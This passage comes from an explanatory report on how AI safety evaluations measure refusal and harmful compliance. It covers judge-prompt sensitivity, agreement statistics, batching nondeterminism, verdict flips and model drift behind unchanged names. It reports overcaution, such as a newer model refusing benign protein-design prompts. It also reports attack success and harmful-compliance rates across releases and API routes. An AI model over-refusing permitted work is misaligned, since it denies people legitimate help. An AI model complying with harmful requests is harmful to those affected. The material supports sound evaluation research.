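Rewording accounts for most of the range. DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% when the judge was instructed to "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when it was instructed to "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Zhang reproduces these system prompts but only summarises the messages that followed them, so differences in those messages may have contributed.

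DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, but the order of the models in the middle changed, and so did the differences between them.

The effect also varies widely by type of harm. Changing the judge's prompt moved the rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright, where the behaviours ask for things like the text of a protected work, and by at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 behaviours, so a swing of 39.6 points there moves the overall rate by about 10 points. The other six categories together could add less than 3 points, even if all their swings went in the same direction. These estimates assume that the category figures pool the six models, which fits the rest of the data. Someone who leaves copyright out, as Dahir did when selecting HarmBench items, would probably find that the wording of the judge's prompt matters much less.

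The swing for harassment was zero because the judge labeled no harassment response as harmful under any of the 12 prompts. There may have been no borderline responses, so the zero swing isn't good evidence that harassment is easy to judge.

Zhang also tried three judge models. Sonnet judged with some of the prompts, MiniMax M2 with others, and GLM-5 with the third wording of every combination. GLM-5 gave the highest average harmful-response rate, at 14.2%, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax and 7.9% for Sonnet. This makes GLM-5 look like the strictest judge. But the third wording also raised rates when Sonnet was the judge, and Zhang's main experiment shows what Sonnet did with the prompts given to the other two:

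| Prompts | Judge in the three-judge comparison | Sonnet with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First and second wordings, whole response | MiniMax M2: 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Third wording, all combinations | GLM-5: 14.2% | 17.0% |

Sonnet was about 3 points stricter than each of the other judges when the prompts were the same. (The Sonnet column is a simple average over the six models.) GLM-5 appeared strict because of the wording it received. Zhang acknowledges that the design partly confounds the judge with the prompt.

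About 4.6% of the judge's outputs were unreadable, and Zhang recalculated the ranges counting these as either safe or harmful. This check offers little support for the paper's main figures because its starting figures don't match them. For GLM-5, the check starts from a range of 6.4 points, while the main results give 18.6.

Zhang's experiment has no human labels, so it can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is more accurate. Zhang concludes only that HarmBench's score is "under-specified", meaning that the benchmark's name and a definition of harm are not enough to determine the number. Publishing the exact judge prompt would fix that, although it wouldn't make the number correct.

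### Why harmless prompts are easier to judge

Zhang measured harmful responses, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit of 21 open models on four benchmarks, suggests that refusals of harmless prompts depend much less on the judge. The correlations mentioned earlier, 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance, are between two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, which labelled the same responses using the same short prompt.

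A correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so the rates themselves are more informative. On ToxiGen, the two judges gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly the same over-refusal rate, 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful-compliance rates that differed tenfold, 0.11% and 1.12%.

This is probably because, after a harmless prompt, the judge only has to decide whether the model declined. If a person asks how to kill a Python process and the model explains it, the explanation can't plausibly be read as harmful. After a harmful prompt, the judge also has to decide whether the content is harmful, which means judging how much detail is too much and whether a warning changes anything. The audit found that disagreements were concentrated in responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety message before the answer.

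The problem is worse when the thing being counted is rare, because false alarms then dominate the error, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the measured rate is about 1.1%. One extra false alarm per hundred responses would therefore produce a gap like the one on ToxiGen. Most of the models also had harmful-compliance rates below 1% on that benchmark, which leaves little real variation for the two judges to agree on and may partly explain the low correlation.

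Harmless prompts can still produce borderline answers. In RefusalBench, counting partial compliance and deflection as refusals raised the refusal rate by 18.0 points on the benign prompts, compared with 13.5 points on the riskiest ones. The judges in the audit may have agreed partly because their prompt had no label for partial answers.

It's also unclear which of the audit's judges was more accurate. One of the paper's authors checked 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with Llama on 47 and with Qwen on 41. At most one judge can be right about a disputed response, so these numbers should add up to no more than 50, but they add up to 88. The paper also reports that the two judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would mean there were no disputed responses to check.

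### Checking a judge against people

Several studies have compared language model judges with human labels, and most found good agreement on whether a model refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge matched the human label on 95 of 100 responses. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which tests whether models help users get around unjust rules, found close agreement between its judge and two reviewers on whether the model helped, deflected or refused. Agreement on harm was much lower, and the judge found harm too often.

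These studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the rate of agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Blind Refusal* reports kappas of 0.89 and 0.93 for the type of response, and 0.56 and 0.50 for harm.

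The adjustment is useful when one label is much more common than the other. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with the author's labels for safety risk 72.2% of the time, while always answering "no risk" would have scored 79.6%. The judge found none of the 11 risky cases, and kappa was 0.14. The same judge scored 98.1% on refusal, with a kappa of 0.79, but the data contained just two refusals, so this kappa means very little.

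A high kappa is evidence only that this judge, with these instructions, labelled a particular sample much as particular people did. The agreement may not hold on harder responses. Dahir found perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) on 74 responses, but warns that this mostly reflects how easy they were. They were short standard refusals, obvious gibberish and a few clear cases of compliance. The *Door-in-the-Face* study deliberately chose difficult responses and found 91.0% agreement, after excluding 11 of 100 on which its two judges disagreed with each other.

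An average can also hide low agreement for a particular judge or criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but values for individual judges and criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

People may not agree with each other much more than a judge agrees with them. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, kappa was 0.61 between the judge and the human labels on one version of the pass-fail boundary, and 0.56 between two people. A judge can hardly match human labels more closely when the standard is so uncertain.

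### How good agreement can hide a wrong rate

Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's errors cancel out. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of how to make audio models refuse harmful requests, compared a language model judge with human labels on 500 responses:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

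The judge and the people agreed on 454 responses, so $p_o = 0.908$. Chance agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{314}{500}\cdot\frac{274}{500} + \frac{186}{500}\cdot\frac{226}{500} \approx 0.512$$

which gives a kappa of 0.81. By the usual standards this is a good judge. But people found 37.2% of the responses unsafe and the judge found 45.2%, so the measured rate is 8 points too high.

A second judge could also make 46 mistakes but split them evenly, with 23 safe responses called unsafe and 23 unsafe responses called safe. Its reported rate would be exactly right, at 37.2%. Its agreement would still be 90.8%, and its kappa would be 0.80, slightly lower than that of the judge with the 8-point error.

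In all 43 of the real judge's false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. With this judge, a model that explains its refusals would look more dangerous than one that refuses in a single sentence.

One-sided errors are common in other studies too, but their direction varies. Seven of the eight errors in the *Door-in-the-Face* study were compliant answers that the judges counted as refusals. The judge in MUSE tended to overcount compliance, and people agreed with only 58% of its "compliance" labels. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tested a detector for a related behaviour, declining to answer for lack of information. The detector counted 43 cases in 100 responses where people counted 33, mostly because it mistook hedging for declining.

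If the two error rates are known, it's possible to predict how far a judge will shift a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship, which for unsafe responses is

$$\text{measured rate} = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true unsafe rate, $q_1$ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and $q_0$ is the share of safe responses that it passes. In the SARSteer data, $q_1$ is 183/186, or 98.4%, and $q_0$ is 271/314, or 86.3%. If these rates held for other models, the judge would report 17.9% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and 94.2% for one whose true rate is 95%. So the error depends on how safe the model is, and it even changes direction, in this case at a true rate of about 89%.

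Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a corrected rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the SARSteer responses, this necessarily turns 45.2% back into 37.2%, because the error rates come from the same 500 labels. On new responses, the correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$, which take a fair amount of human labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, it takes about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. Each model also needs its own labelled responses, because Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one set of labels between models can make a comparison worse if the judge errs more on one of them.

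## How much a score moves when nothing is changed

Two runs with the same model, items, harness and judge usually give slightly different scores. One cause is sampling, because at any temperature above zero the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A model that opens its reply to the lock question with a refusal 80% of the time will open without one in about one run in five.

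Greedy decoding often doesn't remove this variation, because the token probabilities can shift slightly between runs and change which token is most probable.

### How one token changes

The shift comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1.0, because each is less than half a step.

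The order of addition varies because servers process requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers because other users' requests share the batch. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who call this varying load the main reason that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic. Someone evaluating a hosted model usually can't control the load.

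Suppose a model is starting its reply to the lock question. It gives "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a score of 12.5000 and "To" (as in "To pick a lock") a score of 12.4375. These scores are invented, but BF16 does have a step of 0.0625 for numbers of this size, so the two tokens are one step apart. In a larger batch, the sums happen in a different order, and rounding moves "I" down one step and "To" up one step. Greedy decoding now picks "To". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the reply goes on to explain how to pick the lock.

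Yuan and colleagues recorded a real swap of this kind. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Such swaps are rare for any single token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) checked 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model. Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of them (0.19%), and in all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. This test used FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. When they compared formats on the same graphics processor, BF16 gave 320 changes, FP16 45 and 32-bit numbers none.

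Even a rate of 1% per token adds up over a long answer. In another of their tests, 53.8% of answers to maths problems differed at some point when the batch size was 32 instead of 1.

These changes are not strictly random. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same sequences twice with the same batch, no token changed. The effect also depended on sequence length. With sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the top two scores more than half the time, but a batch of 32 never did. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. A laboratory that checks for nondeterminism at only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that its system has none.

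Reasoning models' scores vary more, because these models write more tokens and often have two nearly tied candidates for the next one. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition with 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, compared with 1.71 points for an ordinary Qwen chat model of similar size. On a test with 500 questions, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell to 1.04 points, probably in large part because changes in individual answers average out over more questions. These tests measure accuracy. The refusal studies below may understate the variation in current reasoning models, because they mostly used small models that don't reason at length.

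### How many verdicts flip

Larsen measured how often the verdict on a harmful request changes, using 876 requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 responses.

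A request counts as flipped in this range if the verdict differs for even one of its 20 responses, and those responses include changes of temperature. The range is therefore not the chance that a second run gives a different verdict. Runs at a single temperature are closer to a true repeat. The last two columns of the table estimate how often two such runs would disagree about a request, by combining Larsen's flip rates with the average share of runs that gave each request's most common label.

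| Model | Any flip in all 20 runs | Any flip in 5 runs, temperature 0 | Any flip in 5 runs, temperature 1 | Two runs disagree, temperature 0 | Two runs disagree, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | about 2% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | about 3% | about 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | about 5% | about 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | about 6% | about 9% |

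A second greedy run would change roughly 2% to 6% of the verdicts, and a second run at temperature 1 would change 6% to 12%.

Some of these changes come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the identical responses for 9 of these requests (5.8%). For Llama, this happened for 1 in 643 such requests. Larsen concludes that the judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the requests where the responses differed, it would account for more than half of the 81 flips.

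Using three labels also inflates the share of requests that flip. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests flipped in the 20 runs. This falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

Labels for copyright requests flip far more often than labels for other requests, and copyright requests were also the most sensitive to the wording of Zhang's judge prompts. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. By that definition, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, or about 100, while Llama 3.1 8B had only about 125 unstable requests in the whole set. (The figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to slightly more than 125, so the categories may overlap or one of the figures may be wrong.) A benchmark without copyright items would probably give much steadier verdicts.

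### Whether the flips cancel

The refusal rate can stay the same between runs even when individual verdicts change, as long as equal numbers change in each direction. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested directly for such changes by repeating greedy runs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped.

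The paper reports that the flips "very nearly cancel". Its main measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, moved by 1 to 6 points over four to eight repeats per model. Another appendix gives the largest movement as 1 point, but the wider range is safer to use. Six points is about what we would expect if the flips cancelled only by chance. If 4.3% of 200 verdicts flip, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the measure, two runs typically differ by about 3 points, and the highest and lowest of eight runs can easily be 6 points apart.

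Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching on refusals in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper. All prompts ran at temperature zero, alone or in batches of up to 32. In the first study, of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of the automated labels on safety prompts changed with the batch, compared with 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

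Most of these changes were scoring errors. One reviewer read 63 responses with changed labels and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar's corrected estimate is that batching really changes about 0.16% of verdicts. That figure could be somewhat low, because the reviewer read only cases where the label had changed and would have missed any real changes that the automated scoring didn't catch.

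A second study extended the test to 15 models and found flip rates between 0.00% and 2.39%, without the manual correction. Models whose text changed more often also had more flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is inevitable, since an automated rule can't change its label unless the text changes. The correlation is still useful because checking two sets of responses for exact matches needs no judge and quickly shows whether a model's labels are likely to flip.

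To test the mechanism, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study. The standard version of vLLM, a program for serving models, produced 22 label flips. Batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, produced no flips and no changes in the text. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the 22 flips on this hardware. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batch-invariant kernels can make a model run about half as fast, which may be why providers don't always use them.

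Kadadekar's flips cancelled less evenly. In the 15-model study, 159 flips were from compliance to refusal and 81 were the other way. In another experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards the less safe response. That experiment showed no effect on the overall rate, but it could not have detected a change smaller than 4.7 points, and requests were confirmed to have shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Cancellation is therefore something to check for each setup. But at flip rates this low, even flips all in one direction would move a refusal rate by only a point or two.

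### Repeating the training as well

Some safety claims are about a training method, and rerunning the benchmark on one finished model can't test how repeatable the method is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models on ordinary question-and-answer data. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, giving 150 versions. They tested these on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

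In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data with the same settings had a harmful-response rate of 73% with one training seed and 82% with another, both tested at temperature 0.7. If 10% of verdicts changed between runs, as they did in Larsen's data at temperature 1, two scores on 440 items would typically differ by only 1.5 points. Sampling alone therefore probably can't explain the 9-point gap, and the two versions probably differ in how safe they are.

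Fraser and colleagues also compared temperatures 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average harmful-response rate of the versions based on Llama, but made no clear difference to those based on Mistral. The ranges across training seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one Llama version might have reached a different conclusion. In Larsen's data, the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to count as help. So a higher temperature does not always seem to make a model look less safe.

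### The smallest gap worth taking seriously

A refusal rate can be steady even when many of the verdicts behind it are not. Suppose that a share $d$ of the verdicts differ between two runs on $N$ items, and that each change is independent and equally likely to go either way. The standard deviation of the difference between the two rates is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, $d$ is about 12% and $N$ is 876, so two runs typically differ by about 1.2 points. But 23.6% of the requests changed label at least once across five runs.

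Repeating the run would rarely produce a gap larger than about twice this figure by chance. The same threshold applies to two models that each ran once, if both are about equally unstable.

| Verdicts that differ between runs | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 4% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 12% | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

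A larger benchmark doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. If 4% of verdicts differ between runs, a developer who checks 400 prompts after an update will find about 16 changed verdicts even if the update had no effect. The only remedy is to run each prompt several times. Larsen found that one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

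A majority verdict can also hide a risk, because a model that gives harmful help in two runs out of five counts as refusing. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one compliant response in 20. For half of these, a user would need, on average, no more than about two attempts to get a compliant response.

An evaluator can also measure the smallest gap directly, without estimating $d$. Suppose that five runs of the baseline model give refusal rates of 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%. Their standard deviation, $s$, is 1.6 points. If the new model's scores vary by about as much, the smallest gap that counts as real at the usual 95% level is

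$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of runs behind each of the two scores, and $t$ is 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The result is 6.2 points if each score comes from a single run and 2.8 points if each is an average of five. A published lead of 3 points, based on one run per model, would not be enough here.

This minimum covers only the noise from running the same items again. It doesn't account for the chance that a different set of items would have favoured the other model, which is often the larger source of error. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports run-to-run movement of 1 to 6 points but, with 100 items per condition, treats gaps below about 15 points as unresolved.

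The repeat runs also have to vary the conditions that would vary in practice. Five greedy runs on one machine with the same batches may produce identical text, which would make the smallest meaningful gap between scores appear to be zero. If the published baseline came from a busy commercial service or different hardware, the evaluator needs repeats with different batch sizes and, where possible, on different processors.

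## How a model changes behind the same name

Sometimes a score moves by more than run-to-run noise can explain, even though the evaluator used the same items, settings and judge both times. The usual conclusion is that the model has drifted. At least four different events can produce this result, and each needs different evidence. (An API, in the table, is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.)

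| What happened | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| New release | The developer follows version 4.6 with version 4.7 | The two versions, each called by its own name in the same week, give different results |
| Repointed alias | A name that meant the March snapshot now means the June one | The alias gives different results on two dates, while each dated snapshot gives the same results as before |
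| Changed served system | The provider puts a new filter in front of the same weights | One dated snapshot gives different results on two dates |
| Different routes | A website and an API, or two hosting companies, offer the same name | Simultaneous requests by two routes give different results, while two sets of requests by one route agree |

An evaluator who switches routes between two runs, perhaps without knowing it, sees the same thing as one whose model has changed. Different routes therefore belong in the list, even though they involve no change over time.

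The best-known early evidence of drift comes from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, as described in Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. They also repeated the same questions on the same version and report self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, which give some idea of the noise. Because the study compared two versions of each model, it is evidence about new releases and about what happened to users whose alias moved from one version to the other, not about whether a fixed model changes with age.

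### New releases in one line

RefusalBench provides the cleanest recent comparison of releases. Its 141 protein-design prompts form 47 groups of three, and each group asks for the same task with a benign target (a human protein), a borderline one (a protein from a dangerous pathogen) and a dual-use one (such as a toxin on an official US control list). In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus five times on each prompt, with the same system prompt, temperature and judges.

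| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused equally often. Out of 703 matched attempts, each version refused three that the other answered. Based on the majority result of five attempts per prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Among individual attempts, 112 changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed from a refusal to an answer. This split is very unlikely to be due to chance, according to McNemar's test for changes in paired results.

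Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were of benign prompts and the other two were borderline, so the bottom row alone could mislead a reader into thinking Opus had become safer. Weidener and colleagues describe the change as a loss of calibration with no gain in safety. The loss of calibration is well supported, but the evidence that safety didn't improve is weaker. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement there.

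It is also unclear whether the new weights caused the change. Several details point to a filter:

- On RefusalBench's separate set of 15 harmful requests, every refusal from Anthropic's models came back as a content-filter marker instead of text written by the model.
- In the main test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carry the same reason code, which the harness assigns automatically to responses blocked by Amazon's filter.
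- Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model from the same company, refused 32.3% of the benign prompts, almost exactly the same share as Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

A shared filter may have made most of the decisions for the older models, and Opus 4.7 may have been released with a stricter one. This would also fit the near-perfect match between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which disagreed on only 6 of 703 attempts. Two separately trained models, both sampled at a temperature of 0.7, would normally disagree more often. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole "access path" and say they cannot separate the model's effect from that of the filters with their data. An announced release can therefore include a change in the served system as well as new weights.

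Researchers can run the weights of open models themselves, without the provider's filters. *The Moving Target*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this for three successive generations of four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It tested each generation on five benchmarks with three prompt templates, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 decisions on single items. The average change between neighbouring generations, ignoring direction, was well above the level expected if nothing had changed.

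That comparison with an expected value is necessary because absolute changes can't be negative, so noise alone produces an average above zero. The audit made 200 decisions per evaluation. If two scores near 50% each had independent sampling noise, they would differ by about 4 points on average even with no real change. Absolute changes also can't show whether the newer models were safer. The result does support the audit's practical conclusion that a score for a line of models should not carry over to the next release without a new test. The audit doesn't cover closed APIs or larger models.

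Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared commercial releases, using 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images. People rated how harmful the responses were. These are the attack success rates from the paper's appendix:

| Earlier model | Later model | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
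| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The study used the same prompts in both phases but not the same group of raters. Seventeen people rated the earlier responses and twelve rated the later ones, so some of the apparent drift may be a difference between the two groups. The statistical model's standard errors reflect this, at about 0.06 for most comparisons with GPT-4o within the first phase and about 0.24 for comparisons across the two phases.

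The paper also gives two sets of figures for the earlier models. The success rate of text-only attacks on GPT-4o is 30% in the appendix but 4.3% in the results section. GPT-5's rate on the same prompts is 26%, so the newer model is either slightly safer or far less safe on text, depending on which figure is right. With both sets of figures, the overall rate rises for GPT and Claude and falls for Pixtral. Qwen's rate falls only with the appendix figures, because those in the results section average 34% for the earlier model. I trust the direction of the GPT and Claude results more than their size.

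### Aliases and snapshots

Repointing an alias changes the model for everyone who uses the name, while a new release affects only the people who choose it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) used DeepSeek's release notes to trace the name "deepseek-chat", which stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A paper that gives only this name and no date could be describing any of these releases.

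Providers disclose that the model behind an alias can change. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google as saying that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model" and Anthropic as saying that its aliases "update over time". The hosting company Groq automatically sends requests for older Llama names to newer variants.

The form of a model name doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot, so an evaluator has to check the provider's documentation. All nine model developers in *Silent Updates* offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that users can pin to one snapshot. Two publish a central list of the snapshots that their aliases currently point to. Anthropic's documentation says that, since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names contain no date but still refer to fixed snapshots. This convention is confusing enough that the paper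 contradicts itself about it. Abraham and Bucknall use "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias in one passage, but say in another that names of this form are immutable.

The provider statements in *Silent Updates* cover which model a name refers to, but not whether the filters, hidden instructions and serving software around it will stay the same. Setting the temperature to zero or choosing a random seed doesn't prevent these from changing, since both only reduce variation within whatever system is running that day.

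If an alias gives a different result after two months, it may now point to a different snapshot, or the served system may have changed. Kaplan describes a case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. To find out why, an evaluator would need to have tested the relevant dated snapshots alongside the alias on both dates. If only the alias's results changed, it probably moved to a different snapshot. If a snapshot's own results changed, either the system around it changed or the provider did not keep the snapshot fixed.

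### Changes around a fixed model

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) may have recorded a change in a served system as it happened. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. They used this single question rather than a safety benchmark, but they asked it repeatedly on several dates, both on the companies' websites and through their APIs.

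Around the end of October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled between 70 and 75, with an average of 71.0. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI, the company behind Grok, documented no new version. Between the two sets of tests, its owner, Elon Musk, shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts.

The steady API result is good evidence that the model behind the API name stayed the same and that the change was specific to the website. The post about system prompts suggests that the website used a new system prompt with the same weights. But the website might instead have started sending users to a different model, Grok 4 Fast, which would make this a repointed alias. Grok 4 Fast averaged 70.0 through the API later that month, very close to the website's 71.0.

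A user could settle the question if the website disclosed which snapshot it was running. According to Abraham and Bucknall, none of the seven companies in their sample with both a chatbot and an API discloses this.

### One name, two routes

A difference between routes is easier to establish, because the evaluator can test both at once. In June 2026, an independent researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both directly through Google's API and through OpenRouter, the forwarding service mentioned earlier. The two copies of each request went out at the same time, with identical prompts and visible settings. Eleven language models from different companies judged the responses. By their median verdict, 57% of the responses through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google. All eleven judged the responses through OpenRouter to be harmful more often.

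The harness's automatic measure had first given a wider gap, 57% against 6%. It counted a response as compliant only if it contained a tag marking the request as accepted, whether or not the content was harmful. Every response through OpenRouter contained a tag for either acceptance or rejection. Through Google, 84 of 100 had no tag, and nearly all of these were ordinary prose, around 3,500 characters long on average. The harness counted all 84 as non-compliant, including those that gave harmful help. The measure was therefore accurate for OpenRouter but undercounted compliance through Google, which inflated the ratio between them from about five to about ten.

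Several further checks, all using the tag, narrow down the cause:

- **Repeating the test.** Three days later the rates were 57% and 3%. The total through OpenRouter was unchanged, although 36 of its 100 individual verdicts had flipped.
- **Using one route twice.** With both sets of requests going through OpenRouter, the rates were both about 19%. The two sets disagreed on 18 requests, nine in each direction.
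- **Turning off Google's filters.** Switching off the safety filters that users can adjust made no clear difference. The rate was 3% without them and 5% with them.
- **Fixing the route inside OpenRouter.** OpenRouter can send requests to either of two Google services, which it labels Vertex and AI Studio. The rates were 27% for Vertex and 2% for AI Studio, although both reported the same dated version of the model.

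The check that used the same route twice is the most useful of these because it shows that the harness doesn't create a gap by itself. In the original test, 51 requests got a compliant response only through OpenRouter and none got one only through Google, whereas noise would have produced differences in both directions.

The two routes also gave similar results on the most dangerous requests. Of the 14 that involved things like explosives or mass-casualty weapons, OpenRouter's route complied with two and Google's with one. Of the other 85, which included fraud and hacking, OpenRouter's route complied with 55 and Google's with 5. The threshold for refusing a request seems to differ between the routes, though 14 requests are too few to say much about the most dangerous ones.

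None of this shows which part of the system differed. It could be the weights, hidden instructions, or something OpenRouter changes when it forwards a request. Google's API doesn't accept the dated version name that OpenRouter reports, so even the original comparison might have been between two different snapshots.

In the same experiment, the tagged compliance rate through OpenRouter fell over twelve days, all under one dated version name. Five runs gave rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%, in that order. With 100 requests per run, the difference between the first and last rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 38-point fall.

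OpenRouter may have been dividing its requests between Vertex and AI Studio differently from day to day, which could have changed the measured rate even if the supposedly fixed snapshot stayed the same. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two services had rates of 27% and 2% at the end of the period, and a mixture of those can produce 19% but not 57%. Either at least one of the services had changed since the first run, or the early requests had gone somewhere else.

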